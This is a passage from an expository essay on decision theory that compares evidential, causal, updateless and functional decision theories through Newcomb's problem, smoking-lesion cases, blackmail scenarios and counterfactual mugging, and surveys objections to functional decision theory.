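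Suppose half of all people have the unknown factor, and the predictor fills the box for exactly those people. Of the people with the factor, 90% have beliefs and desires that favour taking one box, compared with 10% of the others. Everyone acts on their own attitudes 90% of the time and otherwise slips, for reasons unrelated to the factor. Someone who knows nothing about her own attitudes should be 82% confident that the box is full if she takes one box and 18% confident if she takes both, so EDT favours taking one box.

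Suppose she looks inward and finds that her attitudes favour two boxes. The probability that the opaque box is full is then 10%, whichever act she performs. Taking one box is worth $100,000 on average, and taking both is worth $101,000. If her attitudes favour one box, the figures are $900,000 and $901,000. Either way, taking both is worth $1,000 more, as in CDT.

The second case is odd, however, because her attitudes favour one box until she notices them, and then she prefers two. Huttegger points out that Eells didn't make clear in his original argument whether the relevant attitudes are her initial or final ones. Richard Jeffrey, who developed EDT, chose the final ones. But the agent has to reach them by deliberating, and Brian Skyrms showed that deliberation can stall.

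In Skyrms's model, the agent starts unsure what she will do and gradually becomes more confident of whichever act currently has the higher evidential value. While she is undecided, her act is strong evidence about the box, so she moves towards taking one box. As she becomes more certain what she will do, her act provides less evidence about the box and taking two boxes starts to look better, which pushes her back. She can end up permanently a little short of deciding to take one box.

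Huttegger thinks she has stopped too soon. Even if the two acts have equal values, she could learn more by continuing to think as long as her act is still correlated with the contents of the box. In his model, the correlation keeps fading while she deliberates, even if her confidence in each act has stopped changing. She may lean towards taking one box at first, but she eventually takes both.

An evidential agent takes one box whenever the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05%, so introspection has to remove nearly all of the correlation for the agent to take both. This seems a lot to ask of a person, though it may be reasonable for an ideal agent. David Lewis accepted that a fully rational agent with complete self-knowledge would never face a Newcomb problem, but he thought decision theory should also advise agents who can't tell exactly how strong their beliefs and desires are.

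The predictor may also know something about the agent that introspection can't reveal. Huttegger accepts that the defence can fail in this case. He adds that an agent who believes this about herself must think that something other than her beliefs, desires and decision rule is affecting her choice.

A gap between choosing and acting causes a similar problem. *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory* discusses a prisoner's dilemma between twins who may fail to carry out their choices. If the twins' slips were correlated, a prisoner could know everything about his own deliberation and still learn something about his twin from what he actually did. Eells also assumed in 1982 that the common cause screens off its effects from each other. Eells and Sober, in *Common Causes and Decision Theory*, later defended EDT without this assumption.

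### Separating the decision from the act

Causal decision theorists can reach the same conclusion without asking what the agent knows about itself. They treat the act as an intervention, like moving a barometer's needle by hand, and draw it in a causal diagram with no arrows leading into it. Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour suggest, as the philosopher Schwarz explains, that everyone could calculate expected utility with the same conditional probabilities. Causal and evidential decision theorists would then disagree only about whether acts are interventions. On Meek and Glymour's view, according to *Correlation, Causation, and Choice*, from the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, people can expect to be better off if they intervene to take both boxes, even though taking one box is the better sign.

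Someone who moves a barometer's needle by hand is acting from outside the weather, but an ordinary choice comes from the chooser's own mind, which the predictor may have examined. Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, bases his case for one-boxing on this difference. He had defended two-boxing since 1976, along with the usual reply that the problem rewards irrationality, but he came to find that reply "self-pitying".

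Spohn thinks decision theorists have blurred an important distinction between action nodes and decision nodes. An *action node* stands for what the agent does. A *decision node* stands for the whole state of mind that leads to the act, including the beliefs, the desires and the decision they end in. The decision may come long before the act, as when a person decides in the evening what to do in the morning. It may also have effects besides the act, since people often read each other's intentions from faces and gestures. Spohn says his whole argument depends on the possibility of such side effects.

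Most decision models contain action nodes but no decision nodes. Spohn calls a diagram that includes both a *reflexive* decision graph, because the agent uses it to think about what causes its own acts. He then replaces Eells's unknown cause with the decision itself:

prediction ← decision → act

In this diagram, deciding to take only one box causes the predictor to fill that box, so a causal agent should make that decision. When the time comes, the agent takes the box. Spohn uses "decided" in a strong sense, in which an agent who has decided does not even plan to reconsider. He uses the same diagram for Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, in which someone is offered a reward for intending to drink a mild poison.

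### How the backward arrow appears

An ordinary decision model leaves out the decision node, since the agent is still making the decision and comparing acts. Spohn wants the ordinary model to give the same advice as the reflexive one, so he sets out rules for deleting the decision node.

Deleting a common cause from a diagram leaves its effects correlated, so the smaller diagram needs an arrow between them. The arrow would normally run from the earlier event to the later one, here from the prediction to the act. But Spohn also removes every arrow into an act that the agent is now choosing, because the agent doesn't need the probability of an act to work out how good it would be. Removing this arrow would lose the correlation. If the predictor had read the decision early but made the prediction after the act, the arrow would have run from the act to the prediction, and Spohn would have kept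 it.

Spohn sees no reason for the timing to matter, since the decision causes both things in either case. He therefore draws all arrows of this kind from the act to the decision's other effects, even when those effects came first. The ordinary model of Newcomb's problem then contains

act → prediction → payoff

and a separate arrow from the act to the payoff. The agent maximises expected utility conditional on its act, and takes one box. The arrow from act to prediction looks like backward causation, but Spohn says it is only what remains of the common cause after one removes the decision from the picture.

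The same rules give a different result for Eells's diagram. In that diagram, the intention influences only the act, so deleting the intention leaves an arrow from the unknown cause to the act. Spohn removes this arrow because it enters an act. No link between act and prediction remains, so two-boxing is the better choice.

### Three kinds of smoker

Spohn tests his method on three versions of a story about smoking and lung cancer, in which a person who wants to smoke is deciding whether to.

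| What causes cancer | Diagram | What could lower the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Smoking | desire → smoking → cancer | Not smoking |
| A gene that also causes the desire | cancer ← gene → desire → smoking | Neither losing the desire nor not smoking |
| The desire itself, by some other route | cancer ← desire → smoking | Not having the desire |

If smoking causes cancer, the person should not smoke. If a gene causes both smoking and cancer, smoking is harmless, and Spohn agrees with other causal decision theorists that someone who wants to smoke should do so. This case has the same structure as Eells's diagram. In the last case, Spohn thinks a rational person would avoid having the desire to smoke and so would not smoke.

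Spohn's advice about the gene is central to his claim that he is still a causal decision theorist. An act can be bad news in all three cases, but in the last two he uses the correlation only when it comes from the decision itself. Every arrow in his reflexive diagrams represents ordinary causation. He also argues that two-boxing can't be what defines CDT, since philosophers classify Eells's theory as evidential even though it favours two boxes.

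I think Spohn is right that a correlation with the decision differs from a correlation with a gene. I am less sure that his smoker should avoid cigarettes. A craving is often hard to get rid of, and if it persists, throwing the cigarettes away does nothing to prevent the cancer. His advice works only if the person can control the desire by reasoning about it, which is more plausible for a decision about boxes than for a craving.

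Causal decision theorists could also accept Spohn's reflexive diagram of Newcomb's problem and still take both boxes. Intervening on the act removes the arrow from the decision to the act and leaves the prediction unchanged. One-boxing follows if the agent evaluates the decision instead.

Another difficulty is that Spohn assumes the agent knows what decision situation it is in. An agent that knew its decision would learn nothing more about the prediction from its act, so Eells's screening-off argument seems to apply to Spohn's diagram too. Spohn avoids this by removing the agent's knowledge of its situation, and everything that follows from that knowledge, from the ordinary model in which the agent compares acts. He therefore disagrees with Eells about where the common cause is and about whether an agent should treat its own decision as known when it evaluates acts.

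### Committed all along

The most obvious objection to Spohn is that people in Newcomb's problem usually first hear about it when they are standing in front of the boxes. The predictor has already acted by then, so a decision made on the spot can't have influenced the prediction. Spohn replies that a rational person may have been committed to one-boxing all along and discovers this only by deliberating. The predictor could have noticed how consistently rational the person was.

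He concedes that this sounds strange and may be the weak part of his account of Newcomb's problem, but he insists that the account has no other weak part. He compares it to beliefs people hold without having thought about them, such as that there are no polar bears in Africa. Similarly, people sometimes think about what to do and find that they had already made up their minds.

This may well describe some people. But if deliberation only reveals an old commitment, then the commitment caused the prediction, and deliberating in front of the boxes has no effect on it. Someone who finds that she was never committed can't change the prediction by committing now. Spohn's diagram seems to fit better when the agent settled on a way of choosing before the predictor examined the agent. This is easier to see if the diagram has separate nodes for the agent's standing rule and the act.

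### Giving the rule its own node

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) provides such a diagram. In a mechanised causal graph, every ordinary node is paired with a *mechanism*, which determines how the node responds to its causes. The mechanism of an act is the agent's *decision rule*. If the agent makes only one decision, its decision rule is the same as its policy. The mechanism of the prediction is the way the predictor turns information into a guess.

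In their diagram of Newcomb's problem, the decision rule influences the act and also influences the mechanism of the prediction:

prediction ← prediction mechanism ← decision rule → act

The act and the prediction both influence the payoff, as before. MacDermott and colleagues can then describe the main decision theories by what an agent does to this diagram. Let D be the act, R the decision rule, O what the agent has observed and U its utility. The notation do(D = d) means that the agent sets D to d by an intervention. The agent picks the act or rule with the highest value of

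- E[U | D = d, O] under EDT,
- E[U | do(D = d), O] under CDT,
- E[U | do(R = r)] under functional decision theory (FDT).

An evidential agent conditions on its act. The act is evidence about the rule, and the rule is evidence about the prediction, so one-boxing has the higher expected value. A causal agent intervenes on the act, which removes the arrow from the rule to the act and leaves the prediction unchanged. An FDT agent intervenes on the rule, which changes both the act and the prediction.

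The formula for FDT also leaves out O, the observation. This matters in a version of the problem where both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts the million in the second box if it predicts that the agent would take only that box after seeing it full. An EDT or CDT agent that sees the million takes both boxes, since its act gives no further evidence about contents it can already see. MacDermott and colleagues call agents *updateless* if they choose a rule without conditioning on what they have seen, and include updateless versions of EDT and CDT in their comparison.

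| Theory | What the agent does in the diagram | Opaque box | Both boxes transparent |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | Conditions on the act and observation | One box | Two boxes |
| CDT | Intervenes on the act, conditions on the observation | Two boxes | Two boxes |
| Updateless EDT | Conditions on the rule | One box | One box |
| Updateless CDT | Intervenes on the rule | One box | One box |
| FDT | Intervenes on the rule, including its logical consequences | One box | One box |

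Updateless CDT one-boxes using only ordinary causal arrows, because the agent intervenes further back in the diagram. It differs from FDT in the prisoner's dilemma against a twin, where only FDT treats the twin's rule as a logical consequence of the agent's own. MacDermott and colleagues also see some resemblance between Spohn's theory and a version of FDT in which the agent chooses an act after updating on what it sees. In that version, the arrow between rule and act points backwards, somewhat like Spohn's arrow from act to prediction.

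Drawing the rule separately also helps keep decision problems coherent. Suppose the predictor in the transparent version tried to predict the act itself, and the agent's rule was to take one box if and only if the million was missing. Any prediction would then be false. In the diagram, the prediction would both influence the act and depend on it, creating a loop. If the predictor instead predicts how the agent would respond to a full box, the prediction depends on the rule and the loop disappears. MacDermott and colleagues recommend treating all accurate predictions as dependent on the rule.

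They also describe how, at least in principle, experiments could provide the probabilities for these models. For CDT, one would find many similar agents, randomly assign them acts in a way the predictor could not foresee, and record what they received. For updateless CDT, one would randomly assign whole decision rules instead. If the box was full more often for agents assigned a one-boxing rule but not for agents assigned only a one-boxing act, the predictor would be tracking the rule. FDT is harder to test because nobody yet knows how to find out by experiment what would happen if a rule had different logical consequences.

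If the predictor responded to a feature of the agent's procedure that the rule leaves out, such as how long the procedure takes to run, the diagram would need another node for the procedure, with arrows to the rule and to the prediction.

### One chooser and three predictors

Suppose Ana will face Newcomb's problem on Friday. On Monday she adopts a procedure for dealing with such problems. On Friday she deliberates, reaches a conclusion and reaches for the boxes. A gene also makes people more inclined to adopt one-boxing procedures, so the part of the diagram that concerns Ana is a chain:

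gene → procedure → conclusion → act

She might face any of three predictors. One tests her DNA on Tuesday and fills the box if she has the gene. Another reads a full description of her procedure on Tuesday. The last scans her brain on Friday and fills the box just after she reaches her conclusion but before her hand moves. Half of all people have the gene. 80% of people with the gene take one box, compared with 20% of people without it, so the DNA test predicts correctly 80% of the time. Suppose reading errors limit the other two predictors to the same accuracy.

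The table shows whether each change could alter the prediction.

| What Ana changes | DNA test | Reading of the procedure | Brain scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her procedure on Monday | No | Yes | Yes, if it changes her conclusion |
| Her procedure on Wednesday | No | No | Yes, if it changes her conclusion |
| Her conclusion on Friday | No | No | Yes |
| Only the movement of her hand | No | No | No |

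With the DNA test, Ana is like the smoker with the gene. An observer who learns that she has adopted a one-boxing procedure should become 80% confident that she has the gene and that the box is full. But adopting the procedure doesn't give her the gene, and if she had adopted it because of a coin toss, the probability would have stayed at 50%. If she chooses by EDT and doesn't know her own inclinations, she may still treat adopting the procedure as evidence that the box is full. If she knows them well enough, Eells's defence applies and adopting the procedure gives her no further evidence.

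If the predictor reads Ana's procedure, adopting a one-boxing procedure on Monday instead of a two-boxing one raises her chance of a full box from 20% to 80%. By Wednesday she can no longer change that chance. If her one-boxing procedure includes a plan to take both boxes on Friday, the predictor will read that plan too. She gains an extra $1,000 only if she departs from the procedure for a reason the description didn't contain.

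With the brain scan, Ana is in the situation Spohn describes. Her conclusion influences both the prediction and her act, so she can raise the probability of a full box from 20% to 80% on Friday, even if she had never heard of the problem before then. Monday's procedure helps only if it affects what she concludes. If she concludes that she will take one box and her hand then slips and grabs both, she keeps the contents of both. She can't plan the slip, because the plan would be part of her conclusion and the scanner could detect it.

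If Ana doesn't know which predictor she faces, she can't work it out from its 80% accuracy. She needs records of people for whom a link in the chain didn't hold, such as carriers who adopted a two-boxing procedure. The DNA tester will have filled the box for all of these carriers, but a procedure reader will have filled it for only 20% of them. She could distinguish a procedure reader from a brain scanner by looking at people who switched from a one-boxing procedure to a two-boxing one on Wednesday and followed it on Friday. The procedure reader will have filled the box for 80% of these people, and the scanner for 20%.

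## Specifying the procedures to choose between

When Ana adopted a procedure on Monday, only the number of boxes it would lead her to take mattered. An agent that expects to face many kinds of problems needs fuller descriptions of the procedures it is choosing between. Ideally, each description is a series of steps that a person could carry out by hand on a small problem.

### One act at a time

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, present EDT and CDT as two versions of one routine:

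1. Update on everything observed so far.
2. For each available act, copy the resulting beliefs and change the copy to show how things would be if the agent did that act.
3. Calculate the expected utility in each copy.
4. Do the act with the highest expected utility.

The theories differ only in how the agent changes the copies. An EDT agent conditions on the act, while a CDT agent intervenes on it.

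Soares and Fallenstein describe a case, *evidential blackmail*, in which this difference is worth $100 million. A trading program owns shares in a company whose chief executive may have to resign over a scandal. The program assigns this a probability of 0.4%, but would lose $150 million if it happened. An honest researcher, who can predict the program perfectly by reading its code, finds out whether there is a scandal. The researcher asks the program for $100 million if there is no scandal and the program would pay, or if there is a scandal and the program would refuse. The researcher explains this rule to the program but doesn't say which of the two situations holds.

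Under EDT, the program calculates that if it pays, there is no scandal and it loses $100 million, and if it refuses, there is a scandal and it loses $150 million. So it pays. Under CDT, it gives the scandal the same probability s whether it pays or refuses, because paying can't prevent a scandal that has already happened. In millions of dollars, paying costs 100 + 150s and refusing costs 150s, so it refuses.

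CDT does worse in *counterfactual blackmail*. This time the researcher has written a virus that would crash the market and cost the researcher and the program at least $150 million each. The virus stays dormant for a day after its release, and the program can stop it only by wiring the researcher $100 million. The researcher is very cautious and will release the virus only if the program is almost certain to pay.

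Suppose the program learns that the virus is out. Under CDT, it pays, because paying costs $100 million and refusing costs $150 million. Under EDT, it also pays, because it already knows the virus is out and refusing would only be evidence of a larger loss. The researcher can foresee this from the code and therefore releases the virus. If the program would have refused, the researcher would not have released the virus and the program would have lost nothing.

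### Commitments

A causal agent that expects the researcher to read its code tomorrow can work out today that it will lose $100 million if its program pays and nothing if its program refuses. It would therefore spend almost $100 million on a way to bind itself to refuse.

One candidate procedure is therefore CDT with a list of commitments. If the list covers the agent's situation, the agent does what the list prescribes. Otherwise, it chooses an act by CDT. The agent adds a commitment whenever it expects this to have better effects than leaving the list as it is.

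An agent that follows this rule will accept some commitments and reject others. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine offering a causal agent two binding commitments. One takes effect before the prediction in Newcomb's problem and binds the agent to take only one box. The other binds it never to smoke, in a world where a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking. The agent would accept the commitment to one-box because it makes the predictor more likely to fill the box, but would reject the commitment not to smoke because it has no effect on the lesion.

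The list's main weakness is that the agent has to think of each situation in advance, and binding itself may take money or effort. It also has to commit early enough, because under CDT a new commitment can't influence a prediction based on an older copy of the agent's code. Retro blackmail exploits this. The agent could cover unforeseen situations with a general commitment to do whatever it would have wanted to commit itself to, but it would then need a way to work out what that was.

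### Policy selection

In policy selection, the agent lists its possible policies, scores each one using the probabilities it had before observing anything, and then does what the highest-scoring policy prescribes for its actual observation.

```
policy_selection(observation):
    for each policy p:
        score[p] = 0
        for each way w that events could go:
            score[p] += P(w if the agent follows p) * U(w)
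    best = the policy with the highest score
    return the act that best prescribes for this observation
```

The observation affects only the last line. If two policies tie, the agent can take the one that comes earlier in its list.

In counterfactual blackmail, the program can choose between two policies for what to do if it learns of the virus. If its policy is to pay, the researcher releases the virus and the program loses $100 million. If its policy is to refuse, the researcher doesn't release the virus and the program loses nothing. Refusing is the better policy, so the program would refuse even if it learned that the virus was out.

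Whether a program should refuse to pay depends on how much refusing lowers its chance of being blackmailed. Suppose the researcher makes mistakes, and blackmails 90% of the programs that would pay and 10% of those that would refuse. Paying then costs $90 million on average and refusing costs $15 million. But if the researcher blackmailed every program, paying would cost $100 million and refusing $150 million, so the best policy would be to pay.

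Policy selection also leads the program to refuse in evidential blackmail. The table gives its losses in millions of dollars.

| Policy | No scandal (99.6%) | Scandal (0.4%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | Asked, loses 100 | Not asked, loses 150 | 100.2 |
| Refuse if asked | Not asked, loses 0 | Asked, loses 150 | 0.6 |

The scandal is equally likely under both policies. A policy of paying only changes the circumstances in which the researcher writes, and it makes the program pay in the 99.6% of cases where nothing was wrong.

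Soares and Fallenstein give a general argument for policy selection. Suppose an agent updates on each observation and then picks the best act given its new beliefs. Its acts after every possible observation together form a policy, which an agent using policy selection can adopt if nothing scores higher. But an agent that updates can't always follow the policy that scored highest at the start. So policy selection does at least as well, judged by the agent's original probabilities. Someone who thinks an agent should judge its acts by its current probabilities could accept this argument and still prefer updating.

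An agent could read "if the agent follows p" in the pseudocode causally, as in updateless CDT, or evidentially, as in updateless EDT. The choice of reading makes no difference in these blackmail cases if the program settles its policy before the researcher reads the code, because the policy then causes the researcher's decision.

### Counterfactual mugging

In both blackmail cases, an agent with the best policy rarely or never has to pay. In *counterfactual mugging*, the best policy costs money half the time. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid after tails. The coin has landed tails, and the predictor is asking for $100.

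| Policy | Heads | Tails | Expected value before the toss | Value once tails is known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay after tails | $10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 | −$100 |
| Refuse after tails | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Under CDT or EDT, the agent updates on tails and keeps its $100. Under policy selection, it pays.

The agent that pays knows that the coin landed tails and uses this fact to look up what its policy prescribes. People often describe it as ignoring its observation, which is true only in the sense that it doesn't change the weights in its calculation, so the $10,000 it would have received after heads still counts at 50%. It pays because it still values what its policy would have brought it in a situation it knows did not occur.

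In most situations, an agent using policy selection responds to what it learns. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill objects that someone who thought he preferred avocado sandwiches, but has since discovered that he prefers hummus, would have to choose avocado because it was better by his earlier beliefs. Demski replies that the comparison should be between policies. Suppose the person was 70% confident that he would prefer avocado, and that a sandwich is worth 1 if he prefers it and 0 otherwise. Always choosing avocado has an expected value of 0.7, and always choosing hummus has an expected value of 0.3. Tasting both and choosing the one he prefers is worth 1, so the best policy already takes the new evidence into account.

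### Updateless decision theory

Updateless decision theory (UDT) began with a question about how an artificial agent should choose. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai (2009) asks the reader to imagine being a decision algorithm that has to choose an output, Y, with access to its own source code, S, and an input, X, that contains all its memories and sensory data.

Dai's original algorithm looked for the best output for the input it had received. He later revised it to look for the best mapping from inputs to outputs. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives the formula. Before the algorithm receives any input, it scores each mapping f by

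EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E).

U(E) is the utility of a course of events E, and M(f, E) is the weight the algorithm gives to E assuming it implements the mapping f. The algorithm saves the best mapping and uses it to look up the answer when an input arrives. This is rarely practical because there are usually too many mappings to score. Even three possible outputs and ten possible inputs give 59,049 mappings.

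The revision matters when copies of an algorithm receive different inputs. Suppose one copy receives the number 1 and another receives 2, and they earn $10 if one presses button A and the other presses B. If the algorithm evaluates its options only for the input it received, it has no basis for choosing either button, because its output for the other input isn't settled. If it scores whole mappings from inputs to buttons, two of them earn $10. It can break the tie alphabetically, so that the copy that receives 1 presses A and the copy that receives 2 presses B.

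This reasoning assumes that both copies will find the same mapping. Soares and Fallenstein call this assumption the other main idea behind UDT. When the agent considers a policy, it supposes that its algorithm selects that policy everywhere the algorithm runs.

### Logical dependence

Yudkowsky and Soares explain the idea with two calculators that are both adding 6,288 and 1,048. If one displays 7,336, the other almost certainly does too, because both displays depend on the same sum, even though neither calculator affects the other. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation *subjunctive dependence*, and others call it logical dependence.

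The calculators probably have some shared history, but they would give the same answer without it. If people and aliens had invented arithmetic separately, their calculators' answers would still match. Other similarities between the calculators may be coincidence. If a calculator in Paris and one in Tokyo are both pink, this doesn't mean the one in Tokyo would have been green if the buyer in Paris had preferred green.

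Decision procedures can depend on each other. Two runs of a deterministic program with the same input must return the same act, even on computers that have never been in contact. A predictor that simulates the program is in effect running it too, so its prediction will match the act unless the predictor makes a mistake.

Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory (TDT) uses this. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, he explains that an agent should choose as though it controlled the logical output of the abstract computation it is running. According to Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, the agent starts with an ordinary causal diagram and adds nodes for logical facts, such as what a function returns. It then intervenes on the node for its own output and follows the arrows as usual. Spohn's graphs are similar but contain only ordinary causes.

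Arbital treats TDT as a special case of functional decision theory (FDT), its successor. The version of FDT that Yudkowsky and Soares set out formally works like this:

```
FDT(model, observation):
    for each act a:
        copy = a fresh copy of model
        in copy, set "output of FDT(model, observation)" to a
        in copy, recompute everything that depends on that output
        score[a] = expected utility in copy
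    return the act with the highest score
```

The model contains a node for the result of the calculation the agent is carrying out. The agent can have a name for this result without knowing what it is, so this isn't circular. Stephen Kleene's standard theorem in computer science shows how a program can contain an accurate description of itself.

Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem is right 99% of the time. If the agent sets its output to "one box", the opaque box becomes 99% likely to be full, and the score is $990,000. Setting the output to "two boxes" makes the box only 1% likely to be full and gives a score of $11,000, so the agent takes one box.

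Even if the agent is by this point almost certain that it will take one box and that the box is full, it still takes only one. It scores two-boxing by imagining that its function returns "two boxes", and in that case the predictor would probably have left the box empty. In the smoking lesion problem, the agent smokes because the lesion doesn't compute or predict anything, so changing the function's output has no effect on it.

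An FDT agent doesn't condition its model on what it has seen, so it uses its observation only to determine which output it sets. In counterfactual mugging, it sets the output that follows tails, and the predictor's payment after heads depends on this output. Paying scores $4,950 again, so the agent pays. If it had first conditioned on tails, it would have given the payment after heads no weight and refused. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of FDT that searches over policies instead of acts, which makes it very similar to UDT.

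Logical dependence can be partial. Soares and Fallenstein describe an opponent in the prisoner's dilemma who does the same as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. With the earlier payoffs, setting the agent's output to "cooperate" gives an expected payoff of 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. Setting it to "defect" gives 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4, so the agent cooperates. The right model is much harder to specify if the opponent only has a rough idea of how the agent thinks, or runs the same algorithm in another programming language with the code disguised.

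### Supposing that a function returns something else

The hardest step in the pseudocode is setting the function's output. What a function returns for a given input is a mathematical fact. If FDT returns "one box" in Newcomb's problem, then supposing that it returns "two boxes" is like supposing that 6,288 + 1,048 is 7,337. Philosophers call claims about what would follow from an impossibility *counterpossibles*. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that nobody has a satisfactory account of how to evaluate them, and regard this as FDT's main drawback compared with CDT.

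The agent can't just condition on the output. Once it knows what it will do, every other output has probability zero, so conditioning on one with the usual formula would mean dividing by zero. Conditioning can also mislead an agent that is still uncertain. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine someone who can pick up either a $1 bill or a $100 bill. If you learned that a sensible person had picked up the $1, you might infer that she had a good reason, such as a stranger nearby paying $1,000 for $1 bills. But while she is deciding, she shouldn't expect such a stranger to appear if she picks up the $1. A comment in the discussion of *What Program Are You* identifies this as an unsolved problem for TDT. Observing that your own procedure had selected an act would be evidence that the act was better, but merely supposing that it had should not be.

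The agent could instead ask what would happen if it used a different function. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this doesn't help, because the predictor has studied the function the agent actually uses. For the prediction to change, the agent would have to imagine the predictor reasoning as though the actual function behaved like the substitute, which is the same impossible supposition as before.

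Soares and Fallenstein also discuss a version of UDT that replaces supposing with proving. The agent lists the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome in turn, it goes through its policies and looks for a proof that the outcome follows if its algorithm returns that policy. It adopts the first policy for which it finds such a proof.

In counterfactual blackmail, the possible outcomes are losing nothing, losing $100 million and losing $150 million. The agent first considers losing nothing. It finds no proof that paying leads to this outcome, because the researcher would release the virus, but it finds a proof that refusing does, because the researcher's prediction would match the output of the agent's algorithm. The agent therefore refuses. Nobody has to tell it where its algorithm is running, since a proof about the outcome has to cover every copy.

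This method can fail because, in standard logic, "if P then Q" is true whenever P is false. Suppose an environment gives a reward of 3 for "high", 2 for "medium" and 1 for "low", and a very simple program always returns "low". Since one can prove that the program doesn't return "medium", one can also prove "if it returns medium, it gets 3", and the search may pick "medium" as the best policy.

Soares and Fallenstein explain that an agent searching for proofs about itself avoids this mistake, as long as the axioms it uses are consistent. If it could prove that it would not select some policy, it could also prove that this policy led to the best outcome. It would then select the policy, which contradicts the proof. But the method requires a way to always tell whether a proof exists, which no computer can do. The method also fails in environments with chance events, where a policy often has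 no single provable outcome.

### Is the impossible supposition necessary?

Schwarz (2018) argues in *On Functional Decision Theory* that FDT's central supposition is undefined and that the theory doesn't need it. He had reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal.

He points out that mathematicians do reason from impossible suppositions when they prove something by contradiction. For example, they suppose that there is a largest prime number and accept whatever follows until they reach an absurdity. An FDT agent that reasoned this way could conclude that if it took two boxes, the opaque box would be empty, and also that the box would contain a million dollars, or a round square.

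Schwarz also doubts that the agent's probabilities would still make sense. The agent presumably remains certain of basic arithmetic while it makes the supposition, but basic arithmetic implies that the supposition is false. The agent would then be certain of contradictory statements, which the ordinary rules of probability don't allow. It is also unclear how much else should change. If changing FDT's output in Newcomb's problem also changed its output in some unrelated problem, the agent might take one box because of the effect this would have on the unrelated problem.

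Yudkowsky and Soares think the difficulty is technical rather than philosophical. Mathematicians discuss what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably contradictory. And an FDT agent needs to answer only fairly narrow questions, such as how a predictor's guess would differ if the agent's function returned something else. This is some reassurance for an agent that doesn't yet know its own output, since nobody knows whether the twin prime conjecture is false either. But an agent that has worked out what its function returns is more like someone asked to suppose that 7 is even.

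Schwarz proposes that the agent instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in this problem". Some possible agents choose A and others don't, so the agent isn't supposing anything impossible. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor will probably have filled the box for the kind of agent who takes one box, so the expected utilities are the same as under FDT.

Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, develops a similar idea, although he favours CDT. He distinguishes two readings of "my decision algorithm", which can refer to one particular function or to whichever function the agent happens to use. "The winning number" in a lottery is ambiguous in the same way. If the winning number was 17, the claim that it could have been even is false of 17 itself but true in the sense that a different number could have won. Similarly, "my algorithm could have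 returned two boxes" describes a real possibility on the second reading. Kocurek thinks this reading is right for most people, who don't know what algorithm they use.

The alternative doesn't always give the same results as FDT. Suppose two programmers who have never met happen to write identical programs, which then play the prisoner's dilemma against each other. Under the alternative, a program that supposes it is the kind of agent that cooperates is supposing that its own programmer wrote something different, which wouldn't have changed the other program. Under FDT, it supposes that the function they share returns "cooperate", so both programs cooperate. Schwarz need not see this difference as a disadvantage, because he thinks it is a mistake to cooperate even with a twin.

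Kocurek's second reading also doesn't help an agent that is certain which function it uses and would remain certain under any supposition. An artificial agent with access to its source code might be like this. For these agents, Kocurek suggests treating the impossible supposition as a change in what words mean. The agent could suppose that FDT returns "two boxes" by considering an interpretation in which "FDT" names a slightly different function. A theorist can describe this agent using ordinary logic, so its probabilities still follow the ordinary rules. But many interpretations are possible, and Kocurek doesn't have a general method for finding the reasonable ones.

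### Which processes compute the function?

Even with a clear account of the supposition, an FDT agent would need to know which parts of the world compute its function. MacAskill argues that there may be no fact about this. He describes a foreign calculator that works like an ordinary one, except that it shows a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one would not. If the minus sign has its usual meaning, the foreign calculator computes the negative of each sum, but if its users read the sign the other way round, it computes the same sums as an ordinary calculator in a different notation. The physical process is the same in either case. So whether a predictor is running the agent's algorithm, and therefore how many boxes the agent should take, could depend on how one chooses to read the predictor's symbols.

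This example may not be a problem for FDT. If you know that an ordinary calculator shows 7,336, you can infer that the foreign one shows −7,336, whatever its users take this to mean. Similarly, a predictor might write "two" in its notes whenever it expects the agent to take one box. As long as it fills the box in the same cases, its action still depends on the output of the agent's function.

MacAskill has a stronger version of the objection. On most accounts of physical computation, a single process carries out many computations at once, because one can match its states to the steps of different algorithms. Part of the American economy might happen to match an FDT agent's function, and the agent would then have to imagine the economy changing along with its choice. A good account of computation would rule this out, but there is no account that everyone accepts. Defenders of FDT can at least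 reply that other theories need such an account too, since anyone who thinks that having a mind is a matter of carrying out certain computations must say which physical things carry them out.

MacAskill also points out that most predictors wouldn't need to run anything like the agent's algorithm. If Scots tended to take one box and English people tended to take two, a predictor could do better than chance by asking where the agent came from. An FDT agent would probably treat this as a mere correlation and take both boxes. Demski suggests that defenders of FDT could accept this. MacAskill replies that FDT would then lose much of its appeal, since the case for one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor worked. But how the predictor works does matter to an agent choosing a procedure, because that choice can't change the agent's nationality, just as it couldn't change Ana's genes.

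A predictor could use many methods between asking about nationality and running a full simulation. MacAskill finds it implausible that a tiny change in the predictor could switch the right choice from two boxes to one. However, any theory that maximises expected utility can switch suddenly in this way. For instance, an EDT agent in Newcomb's problem switches to one-boxing when the predictor's accuracy passes 50.05%. If logical dependence comes in degrees, FDT could have a similar threshold, with the value of one-boxing rising gradually until it overtakes that of two-boxing.

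MacAskill thinks that FDT without an account of logical dependence is less a theory than a "promissory note". *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026) repeats the complaint that FDT is too vague to give real recommendations. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares (2020) concede that a full version of FDT would need a theory of logical counterfactuals and of when two algorithms are similar, though they say FDT can handle the classic problems without one.

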